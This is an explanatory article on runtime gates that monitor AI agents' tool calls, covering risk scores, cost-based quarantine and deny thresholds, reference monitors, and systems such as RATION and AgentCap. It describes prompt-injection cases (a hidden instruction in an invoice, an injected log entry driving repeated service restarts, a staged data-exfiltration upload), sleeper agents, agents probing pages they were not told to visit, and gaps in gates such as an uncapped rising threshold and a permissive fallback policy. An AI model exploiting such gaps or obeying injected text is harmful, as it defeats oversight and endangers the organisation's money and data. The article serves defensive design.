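# Runtime monitoring of AI agents with trust scores, quarantine and deny thresholds

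## What a runtime gate is and where the idea comes from

A runtime gate is software that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and decides whether to allow it. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment interface. Every action begins as a tool call, a structured request that specifies the tool and its arguments, and the gate sits between that request and the tool. The gate can allow the call, deny it, or quarantine it, which means that either the call waits or the agent works under restrictions until a person or another program decides.

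The gate runs outside the model because the model may be the part that fails. Agents read web pages, emails and attached documents, and instructions hidden in that text can change what they do (prompt injection). In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for such gates, Errico (2026) concludes that neither the model nor the software around it can serve as a security boundary. The tool call can serve as one because it is a concrete request in a known format and must pass through the tool's interface before it has any effect. The specification was written by one independent researcher and reports no measurements, but it usefully lists the parts of a gate.

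### One payment, from request to record

Suppose a company uses an agent to read incoming invoices and pay suppliers. Its longtime paper supplier sends an invoice for 4,200 euros. The agent finds the matching purchase order and proposes a transfer.

The gate intercepts the call before the bank's interface receives it. Errico writes an action as a tuple, (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts). Here t is the payment tool, op is the operation "transfer", and p holds the parameters (account number, amount and reference). The identity field, id, covers both the employee the agent works for and the service account whose credentials it uses. The context, ctx, contains the original request, the agent's earlier actions in the session and the sensitivity of the data it has read, and ts is the time.

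The next step is to compute a risk score, a number for the expected harm of this one action, where higher is worse. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the company has set its quarantine threshold at 0.4 and its deny threshold at 0.8. (All figures in this example are invented.) The supplier is an old one and the amount is typical, but the account number differs from last month's. The score is 0.55, between the two thresholds, so the gate holds the payment. A clerk calls the supplier, confirms the new account and releases the money. The gate would have let the payment through at 0.2 and refused it at 0.9, in both cases without the clerk's review.

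The gate then writes a log entry with the call, its context, the verdict and the outcome. Errico asks for a tamper-evident receipt and recommends storing the session history in an append-only log. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so any later alteration breaks the chain of hashes.

Finally, the gate updates the agent's record. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls which capabilities an agent holds, keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. A normal outcome raises the score slightly, and an anomalous one cuts it sharply. From the default starting value of 0.8, one normal outcome gives 0.802 (arithmetic from the published rule) and one anomaly gives 0.56. The agent loses capabilities when its score falls below set thresholds, so whether its next payment is allowed can depend on the outcomes of earlier ones.

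*ActGov* (2026) formalizes the same loop. At step i, the agent proposes a call cᵢ based on the history Hᵢ, the gate returns a verdict vᵢ, and the tool runs if and only if vᵢ is "allowed". A transition function then produces the next history, Hᵢ₊₁, from Hᵢ, cᵢ and vᵢ, so refused calls also affect the history.

### Rules, scores and detectors

People often use "rule", "score" and "anomaly detection" as if they were interchangeable, yet each needs different information in advance.

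"Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" is a fixed rule that gives the invoice agent a yes or a no. It works only if whoever maintains the list keeps it correct and whoever wrote the rule foresaw the case. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language for agents, acknowledges both limits. A monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy, and if an attacker has compromised a directory, the monitor may follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address.

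A score with a threshold combines different warning signs on one scale, so a changed account number, an unusual hour and a round sum can together stop a payment that none of them would stop alone. This requires estimates of how bad each kind of action would be, and someone has to choose the threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a simple version in which a language model scored every proposed tool call and the gate dropped all calls scoring at or above a threshold θ.

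An anomaly detector compares behaviour with a model of normal behaviour and flags departures. To build that model, it needs a history of ordinary payments, preferably free of fraud. Its output is evidence that can enter a rule ("hold any payment flagged as unusual") or add to a risk score, but the detector does not block payments itself. Errico lists anomaly scores among the signals that a policy may refer to. A detector can flag a legitimate payment because it is rare and large, such as a yearly insurance premium, and miss a monthly transfer to a fraudulent supplier who has been on the books from the beginning.

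Rules can also take into account what happened earlier in a session, and Errico sorts actions by how that context affects the verdict. The gate always denies forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database. Context-dependent deny covers actions that policy permits but the session makes suspect. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and send email, but the gate stops it from emailing an outside address just after reading those records. Context-dependent allow covers actions that are denied by default but that the session can justify. If the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data", the gate can let it delete database records or ask a person to confirm the deletion. Context-dependent defer covers cases where the context is too thin or contradictory to decide, so the gate suspends the action. One example is an agent starting to change credentials outside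 the usual maintenance window, and another is the changed account number on the paper supplier's invoice.

The specification's decisions are allow, deny, defer, modify (the gate rewrites the call) and step-up (a person must approve it). Defer and step-up are both forms of quarantine.

### Two ancestors

The blocking part of a gate is an idea more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access. An agent working with valid credentials under somebody else's influence is in a similar position. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. One can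 picture the list as a matrix with users and programs as rows, resources as columns and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. He applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and it failed. The hardware check on memory lapsed while the supervisor program was working on a user's behalf, and the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

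The same requirements apply to the invoice agent, which must have no second route to the bank and no way to change the gate's settings. The size requirement is harder to meet, because a gate that gets its risk score from a large language model contains a component that nobody can test exhaustively. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) object to model-based monitors on similar grounds, arguing that they are probabilistic, can also be affected by prompt injection, and offer no formal guarantee. *Tether* and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) both return to the reference monitor. The latter places the monitor at the point where the agent calls its tools. Its policies cover model calls, messages between agents and tool dispatches, whereas older monitors dealt with machine instructions and system calls.

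The anomaly detector descends from Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model, which keeps a historical profile for each user, compares each new audit record with that profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. The model assumes no particular computer platform, weakness or type of intrusion, so in principle it can flag an attack that nobody has described before. It works from records of what users have already done, whereas Anderson's monitor decides before the act. A gate with a trust score combines the two by keeping a record of behaviour and checking it before the next call runs.

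### What a gate can enforce, and why it needs memory

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a bad one. He proved that every such policy is a safety property, a statement that some "bad thing" never happens. Three conditions define the class:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs that might have occurred.
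- Once the beginning of a run has broken the policy, no continuation can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

"No money goes to an account off the list" meets all three. "Every approved invoice is paid eventually" does not, because the payment could still come after any delay. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes it a safety property, but a gate still cannot enforce it, because the deadline can pass after the agent is halted. Schneider makes this argument about limits on how long a user may wait for a resource. A gate also cannot enforce policies on information flow. Whether an outsider could infer a confidential price from the company's payments depends on what the agent would have paid under other circumstances, and a monitor never observes those runs.

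The usual workaround is to enforce a stricter policy. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built for agents that type shell commands, executes each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even when the written bytes had nothing to do with the first file. Sistla and colleagues accept occasional false alarms to avoid missing a flow. A score threshold involves a similar substitution. A gate can't determine from the steps so far whether a payment is harmful, so it enforces "no payment with a score of 0.8 or more" instead of "no harmful payment". How closely the two policies match depends entirely on the score.

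A gate that keeps no record of earlier actions may be unable to enforce even a policy inside Schneider's class. Schneider describes policies by security automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file and has two states. In the first, the program has read no file and may send. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send there ends the run. A gate that did not track the state could not distinguish a permitted message from a forbidden one.

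Sistla and colleagues give a modern example of the same point. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but the gate must allow the first and deny the third. A gate whose verdict depends only on the current call will treat both uploads the same way and get one wrong.

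Limits on totals work the same way. Suppose the company allows at most 10,000 euros a day to any one supplier, and three invoices of 4,200 euros arrive from the paper firm in a morning. Each is under the limit, but together they come to 12,600. The gate can stop the third only if it has stored the running total of 8,400. The gate also needs a rule for payments whose outcome is uncertain, such as when the bank connection times out halfway. In *Agenra*, an admitted attempt counts against the quota even when its outcome is unknown, which is the cautious choice because the money may have left.

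Schneider notes that a running sum can in theory require unbounded memory, but he saw no practical policy that needed more than modest storage. *ActGov* reduces the history to a finite set of records and checks only those. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access control among the policies that monitoring can enforce. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a property of the whole path of actions. Its example is an audit agent that reads invoices. Each step can change the remaining budget, the approvals and the available evidence, so the runtime has to evaluate its policies again as the work proceeds.

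Schneider's monitor terminates the program, while a runtime gate usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. A monitor that can suppress single actions or insert its own can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. But letting the agent continue also carries a risk. In five cases in the experiments of *What Can Be Enforced?*, blocking a flagged call led the agent onto a path that ended in a different attack, although the gate did much more good than harm overall.

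### Counting a gate's errors

Schneider points out that forbidding more runs never violates a safety property. A gate that denies every payment therefore enforces the supplier-list rule perfectly, but no supplier gets paid. Judging a gate requires counting both false alarms (harmless actions that it flags) and misses (harmful actions that it lets through). The invented counts below cover 1,000 payments, and "flagged" means either quarantined or denied.

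| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 (false alarms) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful payments that the gate flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are harmful, 40 of 78, or about 51%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless payments that the gate flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. A vendor might advertise the 4%, but the same 38 false alarms make up nearly half of the flagged payments a clerk has to review. Precision falls as the base rate (the share of all payments that are harmful) falls, even if the gate stays the same.

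False-alarm rates also depend on the unit counted. Sistla and colleagues report that Tether stopped every in-scope attack on two benchmarks of coding tasks, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. Those rates are shares of whole runs, and include only runs in which Tether could trace every action. They are not comparable to rates per call, because a long run contains many calls, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

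A gate's precision cannot always be calculated. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested its gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's tasks. With the selected judge, the gate reduced the attacks' success, but only by stopping 78% of all proposed calls, and 91% in the banking tasks. AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded over a whole episode and does not label each call as harmful or harmless, so its results don't show what share of the stopped calls were harmful. If the same gate held calls for review instead of dropping them, and the invoice agent's work resembled the banking tasks, a clerk would have to review about nine in ten calls.

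## Scoring the risk of an action and setting two thresholds

The paper supplier's payment scored 0.55, and the company's thresholds were 0.4 and 0.8. The right thresholds depend on what the score measures. If the score is the probability that a call is harmful, both thresholds can be calculated from three costs. If it is a sum of points, someone has to compare past scores with past outcomes before the thresholds can be worked out.

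### Points, probabilities and budgets

There is little disagreement about what a risk score should consider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five factors: the action, the resource it touches, the context (including whether untrusted text has influenced the call), the chain of delegation, and any departure from the usual sequence, volume, destination or arguments. For the invoice agent, the action is a transfer, the resource is a bank account, the context is an invoice from outside the company, the delegation is an employee's authority to pay, and the departure is a new account number.

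Combining the warning signs into one score is harder. The simplest method is to add points. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) does this on a scale of 0 to 100, and at its standard setting it sends actions to review from 40 and denies them from 70. Anyone can recompute such a score by hand, which helps in an audit. But each warning sign then adds the same amount regardless of the others, even though deleting a table is serious in production and trivial in a test database. Adding points also misses dangerous sequences, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outsider, unless the designer anticipated the combination and gave it its own points.

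Sums can also let many trivial items outweigh one serious one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores whole agents by the formula R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, where I is impact, A is autonomy, and T is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. One read-only agent in its inventory has impact 2, autonomy 1, and 60 tools worth half a point each. Simply adding I × A to the uncapped T would give 2 + 30 = 32, near the top tier. The capped formula gives 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, well inside the lowest tier. However, the cap also means that tools of that class add nothing to the score after the fortieth (arithmetic from the published formula).

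A high score of this kind does not trigger quarantine in *Recursive Governance*, because every important agent would then be quarantined. *STARS* (2026) scores an agent's use of skills (packaged capabilities it can invoke) and makes a similar distinction. A skill's permissions and origin determine a fixed prior risk, while the risk of one invocation also depends on the user's request and the run so far. For example, a payment tool can always do harm, so the gate has to assess each payment.

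The main alternative to points is expected loss. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) defined the risk of an access as the probability of damage times the value of the damage. They wanted to loosen rigid clearance rules that kept people from information they needed. Their system allows any access below a "soft boundary" and denies any above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, a sandbox or a deduction from the user's risk budget. The organisation can move both boundaries, so a brokerage might open sensitive research to more traders during a market crisis.

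The damage was easier to estimate than the probability, since secrecy levels already reflect how much a leak would hurt. For the probability, Cheng and colleagues computed an index of temptation, which rises with the document's sensitivity and falls with the reader's clearance, and converted it with an S-shaped curve. A separate term covers slips of the tongue. With their example settings, a level-5 reader has a 5.6% chance of deliberately leaking a level-5 document, a level-4 reader has a 21% chance, and a level-3 reader is almost certain to leak it. The most trusted reader still has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, because the chosen curve goes no lower. Cheng and colleagues concede that the probabilities are guesses, and require only that they rise with the index. They add that all access policies are guesses.

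Using expected loss also means treating a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros the same as a certain loss of 100 euros. An organisation that could not survive the larger loss may consider the 1% chance worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest also taking the variance of the loss into account.

Like the daily limit per supplier, a limit on total risk needs a running total. Expected losses add up whether or not the events are independent, so a hundred payments with an expected loss of 4 euros each have a total expected loss of 400 euros. A risk budget counts each action's risk toward that total. In the credit-card scheme that Cheng and colleagues propose, an access in the middle band reduces the user's credit by the amount its risk exceeds the soft boundary. They claim that this keeps the organisation's total risk below the sum of its users' credit lines, but it doesn't quite, because accesses below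 the soft boundary use no credit and a user can make any number of them. Their prototype at IBM fixes this by deducting the whole estimated risk of each job.

A budget still treats total damage as the sum of the damage from each action. Cheng and colleagues point out a familiar exception, in which individually harmless documents reveal a secret when combined.

### Two thresholds from three costs

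Let P be the probability that a proposed call is harmful. Allowing a harmful call costs M, refusing a harmless one costs B, and a review costs Q. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs of the three verdicts are:

- allow: P × M
- quarantine: Q
- deny: (1 − P) × B

Allowing an action has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when P × M < Q, or P < Q/M. Denying it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when (1 − P) × B < Q, or P > 1 − Q/B. The gate should quarantine the action when P is between those two values.

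Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company 10,000 euros, a wrongly refused invoice costs 50 euros in late fees and other expenses, and a clerk's phone call costs 5 euros. The quarantine band then runs from 5/10,000 = 0.0005 to 1 − 5/50 = 0.9.

| P | Allow (euros) | Quarantine (euros) | Deny (euros) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5 | 50 | allow |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 49.50 | quarantine |
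| 0.8 | 8,000 | 5 | 10 | quarantine |
| 0.95 | 9,500 | 5 | 2.50 | deny |

The band starts at a low probability of fraud because one missed fraud costs as much as 2,000 phone calls, and it extends to a high probability because a wrongly refused invoice costs as much as ten calls. Even a payment that is 80% likely to be fraudulent is therefore worth a call.

Designers of security products can easily forget the term B, but access-control research has long included something like it. *Situational Awareness based Risk-adaptable Access Control* describes a 2009 proposal by McGraw in which each decision weighs security risk against "operational need".

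Without a reviewer, the gate needs only one threshold, B/(M + B), which is about 0.005 here. The band shrinks towards that point as reviews become more expensive, and vanishes when Q reaches MB/(M + B), or 49.75 euros. The gate should therefore stop requesting reviews once a review costs about as much as wrongly refusing the payment. The band also vanishes when the possible damage is small, since a call that can do at most 5 euros of damage never justifies a 5-euro review.

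Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for pattern recognition, in which a classifier declines to classify a pattern if even the most probable class is not probable enough. The best cut-off depends on how much an error costs relative to declining. Chow called declining "rejecting" the pattern, which corresponds to quarantine here, not to deny. If both kinds of error cost the same amount E and a review costs Q, the quarantine band runs from Q/E to 1 − Q/E. This band is symmetric around one half and vanishes when a review costs half as much as an error. The invoice agent's band is asymmetric because one of its errors costs 200 times as much as the other.

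Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the share of patterns rejected at each cut-off. As the cut-off moves, the patterns that leave the rejected group are exactly at the cut-off, so their chance of being misclassified is known. The same method could estimate the errors in a gate's automatic verdicts from counts of held calls, without labelling any calls, but only if the gate's probabilities are right.

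### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer releases a harmful call with probability m and refuses a harmless one with probability f. A review costs Q + PmM + (1 − P)fB on average, and the thresholds become:

- allow below (Q + fB) / ((1 − m)M + fB)
- deny above ((1 − f)B − Q) / ((1 − f)B + mM)

With the same costs as before, these formulas give:

| Reviewer | Allow below | Deny above |
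|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.0005 | 0.90 |
| Releases 1% of harmful calls | 0.0005 | 0.30 |
| Releases 10% of harmful calls | 0.0006 | 0.043 |
| Releases 10% of harmful calls, refuses 5% of harmless ones | 0.0008 | 0.041 |

The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls sharply, because each fraudulent payment sent to the clerk now has some chance of costing 10,000 euros, whereas refusing it outright costs nothing. If the clerk misses one fraud in ten, the gate should refuse a payment with P = 0.05 without asking, although 19 in 20 such payments are genuine. With these costs, there is still a band between the thresholds as long as m and f add up to less than about 0.9, so even a poor reviewer is worth asking about some calls.

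The prompt that the gate shows the reviewer also affects m and f. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rejects a bare "Allow this action?" in favor of a prompt that shows the operation, the endpoint, the arguments, the classes of data involved, the sources that influenced the call and the scope of the delegated authority. The reviewer can then approve once, narrow the scope, edit the arguments or deny. Reviewers who see too many of these prompts start to approve them mechanically, so a wide quarantine band can raise m.

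### Why points break the derivation

Everything above requires a calibrated P, meaning, for example, that 1% of the calls scored 0.01 are harmful. A sum of points can at best rank calls correctly by risk. *STARS* treats ranking and calibration as separate qualities because a score can do well on the first and badly on the second.

The company could still use a good ranking by looking up what share of past calls at each score proved harmful, then placing its thresholds where that share crosses 0.0005 and 0.9. The lower threshold is harder to place because, at a rate of one in 2,000, even 20,000 reviewed calls near that score would include only about ten harmful ones. And if a total of 50 can come from either "new account, ordinary amount" or "old account, strange hour", P may differ greatly between the two cases, and then no single cut-off suits both.

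Points also tend to mix likelihood with severity, but the deny rule depends on likelihood, P, alone. Even a sound estimate of expected loss is enough only for the allow rule, which compares P × M with Q. For example, a payment with a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros and another with a 95% chance of losing 105 euros both have an expected loss of about 100 euros. With the costs above, the gate should quarantine the first and deny the second. The hard boundary of Cheng and colleagues is based on expected loss, so it would treat them alike. That boundary makes sense as a cap on the risk an organisation will tolerate, but it does not minimise cost.

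We can test a published pair of thresholds by using the formulas to work out the costs they imply. In *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), a small auditing model rates the risk of each flow from 0 to 1. It may allow a flow on its own authority only if the rating is 0.20 or below and both its uncertainty and the residual risk are low. It may block a flow rated 0.75 or above. If those ratings were probabilities, the two limits would minimise cost only when a miss cost as much as five reviews and a wrongful block as much as four (calculation from the published thresholds). A leaked password costs far more than five reviews, so the ratings must mean something other than probabilities. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 in the invoice example are even less plausible, because they would require a wrongly refused invoice to cost twice as much as a fraudulent payment.

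The problem is well known outside security. *Classification with rejection based on cost-sensitive classification* (2021) describes a common approach in which engineers treat a classifier's output as its confidence and set the cut-off by hand. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off. Its evidence comes from remote-sensing images. A gate could similarly use separate thresholds for payments, emails and deletions, each fitted to past outcomes for that type of action.

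### RATION: limits taken from past runs

Another option is to count what the agent does instead of estimating a probability. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built such a gate, *RATION*, at the AI search company Perplexity with Purdue and Rutgers universities. Their main concern is prompt injection, including attacks in which every step is permitted. For instance, an injected log entry might make an agent restart a service repeatedly until nobody can use it. RATION checks each call against rules and keeps several running totals, which it never merges into one score.

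Some of the rules come from the user's request. Before the task begins, and so before the agent has read anything from outside, a language model called the Provisioner uses the request, the task category and the tool descriptions to write constraints on tool calls. A constraint can set a permitted value ("send only to this address"), a limit per action ("at most $200 per transfer") or a limit on a total ("at most three emails").

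RATION derives limits from past runs. It sorts past requests into categories, which in a banking benchmark are account review, payments, profile management and a catch-all. For each category, it lists the tools that earlier harmless runs used. It also records three quantities per run: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). The threshold for each quantity is the 95th percentile of those runs, which is the third-highest value when there are 40 runs and the highest when there are fewer than 20.

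If new harmless runs resemble the old ones, about 5% will exceed each of these thresholds, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three (calculated from the published rule). The percentile therefore sets a false alarm rate without using M, B or Q.

The gate enforces hard limits by blocking any call that breaks one of the user's constraints or uses an unlisted tool, and it tells the agent which rule the call broke. If a call would take a total over its behavioural threshold, the gate only holds the call, tells the agent which total is affected and asks it to reread the user's request. The agent can drop the action or propose it again, and the gate raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value.

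One weakness in the set-up is that RATION falls back on its loosest policy if the Provisioner twice fails to return a valid category. That policy allows every tool, uses the highest thresholds and applies no constraints from the user's request.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks and always derived the historical limits from tasks other than those being tested. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each cell gives the percentage first without RATION and then with it.

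| Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 → 16.5 | 65.7 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 80.4 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 → 1.4 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 68.3 → 63.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 → 0.0 | 58.2 → 76.9 | 86.0 → 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 59.0 | 77.8 → 80.0 |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both lower attack success and more completed tasks under attack on any benchmark. A filter that gives the agent a fixed set of tools reduced attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

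The near-zero results are less impressive than they look, because Du and colleagues ran the last three benchmarks with GPT-4.1, an older model. They did so partly because attacks on the newer GPT-5.4 rarely succeeded even without a defence, in 0.0% of AgentDyn runs and 0.2% of AgentDojo runs. DTap, which they ran with GPT-5.4, is the more informative test, but its average hides large differences. Attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medical tasks. In coding, it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 85.4%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the gate has less structure to check when tools accept free-form commands, which may explain the coding result.

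They also added the controls one at a time. On AgentDyn, the user's limits on single actions cut attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's limits on totals brought it to 9.1%, the tool list to 5.9% and the behavioural thresholds to 1.4%. The behavioural thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom part of DTap, the hard limits cut attack success from 42.3% to 6.4%. The behavioural thresholds did not lower it further, although the agent completed slightly more tasks. On these attacks, then, the hard limits accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. The exact level of the behavioural thresholds also made little difference on AgentDyn, where attack success was 1.1% with thresholds at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the highest past value.

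Running totals may be more useful when nobody is attacking. In one test, a web page the agent needed was missing. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 10 of 12 runs, for example by probing pages it had no instruction to visit. In another, a website refused requests because there were too many, and 2 of 18 runs turned unsafe. RATION prevented all 12 unsafe runs across the two tests, while the best of the other defences still left three in the missing-page test. The samples are small, and a language model judged the runs. The tests also used the complete system, so parts other than the running totals may explain some of the improvement.

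Attacks optimised specifically against RATION succeeded in up to 15.7% of telecom runs, and in 1.2% after Du and colleagues added an integrity check.

In the telecom domain, RATION used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent, but fewer than most of the defences that re-run the agent or write detailed policies. Its need for good histories may be a greater practical burden than the extra tokens. When Du and colleagues replaced real past requests with synthetic ones, attack success changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark, but the share of ASB tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

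### A threshold that rises by half each time

A running total never goes down. If RATION left a threshold where it was, an agent that had passed it would meet a hold at every later call. Take a threshold of 20 calls and a legitimate job that needs 200. Even if the gate let each call through on its second proposal, the agent would have to justify itself 180 times. Under the actual rule, the holds come at calls 21, 31, 46, 68, 102 and 152, so there are six. A job of 1,000 calls would meet ten. (These and the following figures are calculations from the published rule.)

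Raising the threshold by half after each hold weakens the limit. After six holds, the threshold has grown from 20 calls to about 228 (20 × 1.5⁶), and the rule sets no maximum. The threshold also rises regardless of how the agent responds. Even if a hold makes the agent abandon a harmful action, the gate then allows 50% more activity before the next check. An agent that repeatedly restarts a service could continue after every hold by proposing the restart again. Only a hard limit, such as a user-set cap on restarts, would stop it.

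The rule also fails in the opposite direction when the threshold is zero. If 97% of past runs in a category changed no data and 3% did, the tool list includes the tools for changing data, but the 95th percentile for their use is 0. The threshold, 1.5 times that percentile, is also 0, so the rule as published would hold every proposed call to those tools.

In the cost model's terms, the agent is acting as its own reviewer. Q is small, since a hold takes only one more model turn. But m is unknown and probably high, because the agent reconsidering the call has already read any injected text that prompted it. Du and colleagues varied the percentile, the task categories and the Provisioner's model in their sensitivity tests, but not the factor of 1.5. They built this kind of hold for benchmarks that run without people, and expect an interactive product to ask the user instead. A second, fixed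 ceiling at, say, three times the original threshold would keep most of the saving. The 200-call job would be held three times before going to a person at call 61.

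## Trust scores that rise and fall with an agent's record

RATION's running totals cover a single run, but an agent's trust score carries over from one task to the next, so a gate can treat the same call differently depending on which agent proposes it. Suppose two agents each propose an ordinary payment to a known supplier, and that one such payment in 10,000 is harmful among agents with spotless records, compared with one in 100 among agents that a detector has flagged twice this week (both figures are invented). With the costs from the invoice example, the cheapest verdict is to allow the payment if the agent has a spotless record and hold it for a clerk if the agent has been flagged twice.

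Basing trust scores on an agent's record only works if past behaviour predicts the next action. It often does when the cause of the trouble persists, such as a badly written prompt, a faulty tool or planted text in the agent's memory, but not when the cause is in the next document the agent reads. An agent that has paid 2,000 invoices correctly can still follow an instruction hidden in the next one, and its good record would then count in favour of the harmful payment. *AgentCap* limits this danger by making trust one of seven conditions that every call must meet, so a high score cannot make up for a forbidden purpose or a recipient's account number that came only from an untrusted document.

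### Two update rules

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for traders in online markets. After g good outcomes and b bad ones, the score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The formula adds 1 and 2 because it treats every success rate as equally likely before there is any evidence, which is equivalent to starting with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. A trader with no history therefore scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 8/10, or 0.8. The name refers to the beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates that narrows as evidence accumulates. A trader with 799 good outcomes and 199 bad ones also scores 0.8, but the standard deviation of its curve is 0.013, compared with 0.12 for the trader with eight outcomes (calculated from the standard formula).

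Jøsang and Ismail added two options that are useful for gates. A forgetting factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the old counts each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the weighted count of good outcomes can't exceed ten, so the score can't rise above 11/12. Outcomes can also carry weights, so that a large sale counts for more than a small one.

AgentCap stores only the score, t. A normal outcome changes it to t + r(1 − t), which closes a fraction r of the gap to 1. An anomalous outcome changes it to t(1 − d), which removes a fraction d of the score. The defaults are a starting score of 0.8, r = 0.01 and d = 0.3. The scores below are calculated from the two published rules, with no forgetting or weights in the beta column.

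| History | Beta reputation | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes yet | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 anomalies | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 7 normal outcomes, then 1 anomaly | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 100 normal outcomes | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 100 normal outcomes, then 3 anomalies | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 normal outcomes, then 3 anomalies | 0.996 | 0.34 |

A long good record protects an agent almost completely under the beta rule, but hardly at all under AgentCap's. The beta score reacts far too slowly if somebody hijacked the agent this morning, because last year's good behaviour is then irrelevant. But if the three anomalies were false alarms, AgentCap has discarded a thousand pieces of good evidence.

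Designers of agent systems mostly prefer scores that drop fast. *DynaTrust* (2026) is a defence against "sleeper" agents, which behave well until something activates them. It keeps the beta distribution but gives bad outcomes much more weight than good ones, so one confirmed malicious act can collapse the score, and recovery takes a long series of good interactions. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to levels of authority, which an agent gains slowly and loses at once.

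### AgentCap's sweep of 23 configurations

With the default settings, three anomalies in a row lower an agent's trust score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second anomaly, the agent loses its authority to write data. The third takes the score below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all the agent's capabilities and sandboxes it, which means the agent gets no new ones.

AgentCap's developers varied one setting at a time to see how many anomalies it took to reach the sandbox.

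| Setting varied | Values tried | Anomalies to sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Decay d | 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 | 10, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Recovery r | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 3 in each case |
| Threshold for losing sensitive capabilities | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 3 in each case |
| Sandbox threshold | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Starting score | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

Each trial also included one legitimate request, and AgentCap authorised it in all 23 configurations. This is weak evidence that the rule is safe for harmless agents. Every count in the table can be calculated without running the system, by multiplying the starting score by (1 − d) until the result falls below the sandbox threshold. The recovery rate made no difference because there were no normal outcomes between the anomalies.

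We learn little from the legitimate request either. It passed even with a starting score of 0.6, so it can't have been for a capability that requires 0.8, as payments do in AgentCap's sample banking policy. With d = 0.7, the first anomaly leads straight to the sandbox, so in that trial the request must have come before any anomaly or from a different agent. The sweep did not test three conditions that an agent would meet in everyday use: a mix of normal and anomalous outcomes, false alarms, and retries by a harmless agent after a refusal.

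### Where the score settles

Suppose a share p of an agent's outcomes count as anomalous, and that they occur independently of each other and of the score. If the current score is t, the expected next score is

(1 − p)(t + r(1 − t)) + p × t(1 − d).

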